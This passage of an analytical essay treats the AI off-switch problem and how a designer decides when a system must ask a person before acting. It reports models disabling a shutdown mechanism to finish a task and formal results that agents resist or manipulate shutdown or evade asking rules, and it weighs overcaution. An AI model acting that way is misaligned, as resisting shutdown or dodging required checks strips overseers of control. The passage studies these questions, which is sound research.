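Defenders of deference by uncertainty can reply that a robot with a reasonable prior would be right to overrule an unreliable person. Neth accepts this. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly. If they have to specify the right prior over those preferences, the task may be just as hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which contains an earlier version of Benavoli and colleagues' result, leaves the effect of the prior to future work.

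*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even a robot with a correct prior, helping a perfectly rational person, should sometimes avoid being switched off if it knows things that the person doesn't. It also shows that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less.

It is unclear how well this theory describes current AI systems. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. However, Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This behaviour fits the theory, but it could also come from habits learned in training that don't involve estimating anyone's utility.

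### The system's choice and the designer's

By its own credences, the system that acts at 0.999 chooses correctly, and asking would be irrational. Its designer has a different decision to make, with different credences. Suppose she thinks there is some probability $w$ that acts the system rates at 0.999 are right only 80% of the time, and that otherwise the system is accurate. Making it ask every time loses 0.4 if it is accurate and saves 19.5 if it isn't, so she should do so when

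$$19.5w > 0.4(1-w)$$

This holds when $w$ is above about 2%. At that point, her credence that a given act is right is 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.995, which is the threshold for asking. She maximizes expected utility by building a system that doesn't maximize it by the system's own credences. The two choices conflict only because she is less confident than the system that its acts are right.

She often has good reason to. She may have seen how earlier systems performed, and she knows that planning selects acts whose value the model exaggerates, so the system is less reliable about the acts it proposes than its record on ordinary predictions would suggest. Her mistakes are also repeated in every copy of the system, since the copies share the same wrong credence. And some acts can't be undone. Neth mentions a robot that is confident enough in its plan against climate change to carry it out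 without asking, although the plan will turn the sky permanently orange.

The main argument against building in such a rule is that she could correct the credence instead. If she has a record in which 80% of the acts rated at 0.999 were right, she can have the system use 0.8, and the plug-in policy will then lead it to ask. This would also improve decisions that the rule doesn't cover. When nobody is available to answer, a system with the corrected credence does nothing, while one that still uses 0.999 acts and loses 12 on average. But she can't make this correction for rare or new kinds of act, because there is no record of them to use.

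An agent can also be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that if a designer makes a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, it defers more but becomes less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more acts to choose from. The strongest penalties in Ni and colleagues' tests had a similar effect. Constant questions could also make the person careless. If her error rate rose from 0 to 0.2, asking would be worth 7.5 instead of 9.49 for an act with a 0.999 chance of being right, and only 1.9 for an act with a 0.8 chance.

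A rule can also give the system a reason to get around it. By its own calculation, having to ask lowers its expected utility by 0.4 each time, so if it is otherwise free to maximize expected utility, it would accept a loss of up to that much to avoid asking. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Benavoli and colleagues respond by changing the utilities so that obeying a shutdown instruction has absolute priority, and the value of the task matters only between acts that obey equally well. No credence about the task, however high, can then justify disobedience. But if such a system still weighs outcomes by probability, a one-in-a-billion difference in its chance of obeying outweighs everything else it could achieve,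 so it might spend all its time checking whether anyone has told it to stop.

The designer may not need a permanent rule. She could make the system ask about its first ten acts and treat every refusal as final. By the system's own credences, this loses 4 in total. If its acts are right 80% of the time and the person makes no mistakes, the chance of at least one refusal is 89%, compared with 1% if the system's credence of 0.999 is accurate. A single refusal would therefore be strong evidence of overconfidence, and the designer could keep requiring the system to ask. Ten approvals would give her much less evidence about later acts of a different kind, especially if the system has learned by then to plan further ahead.
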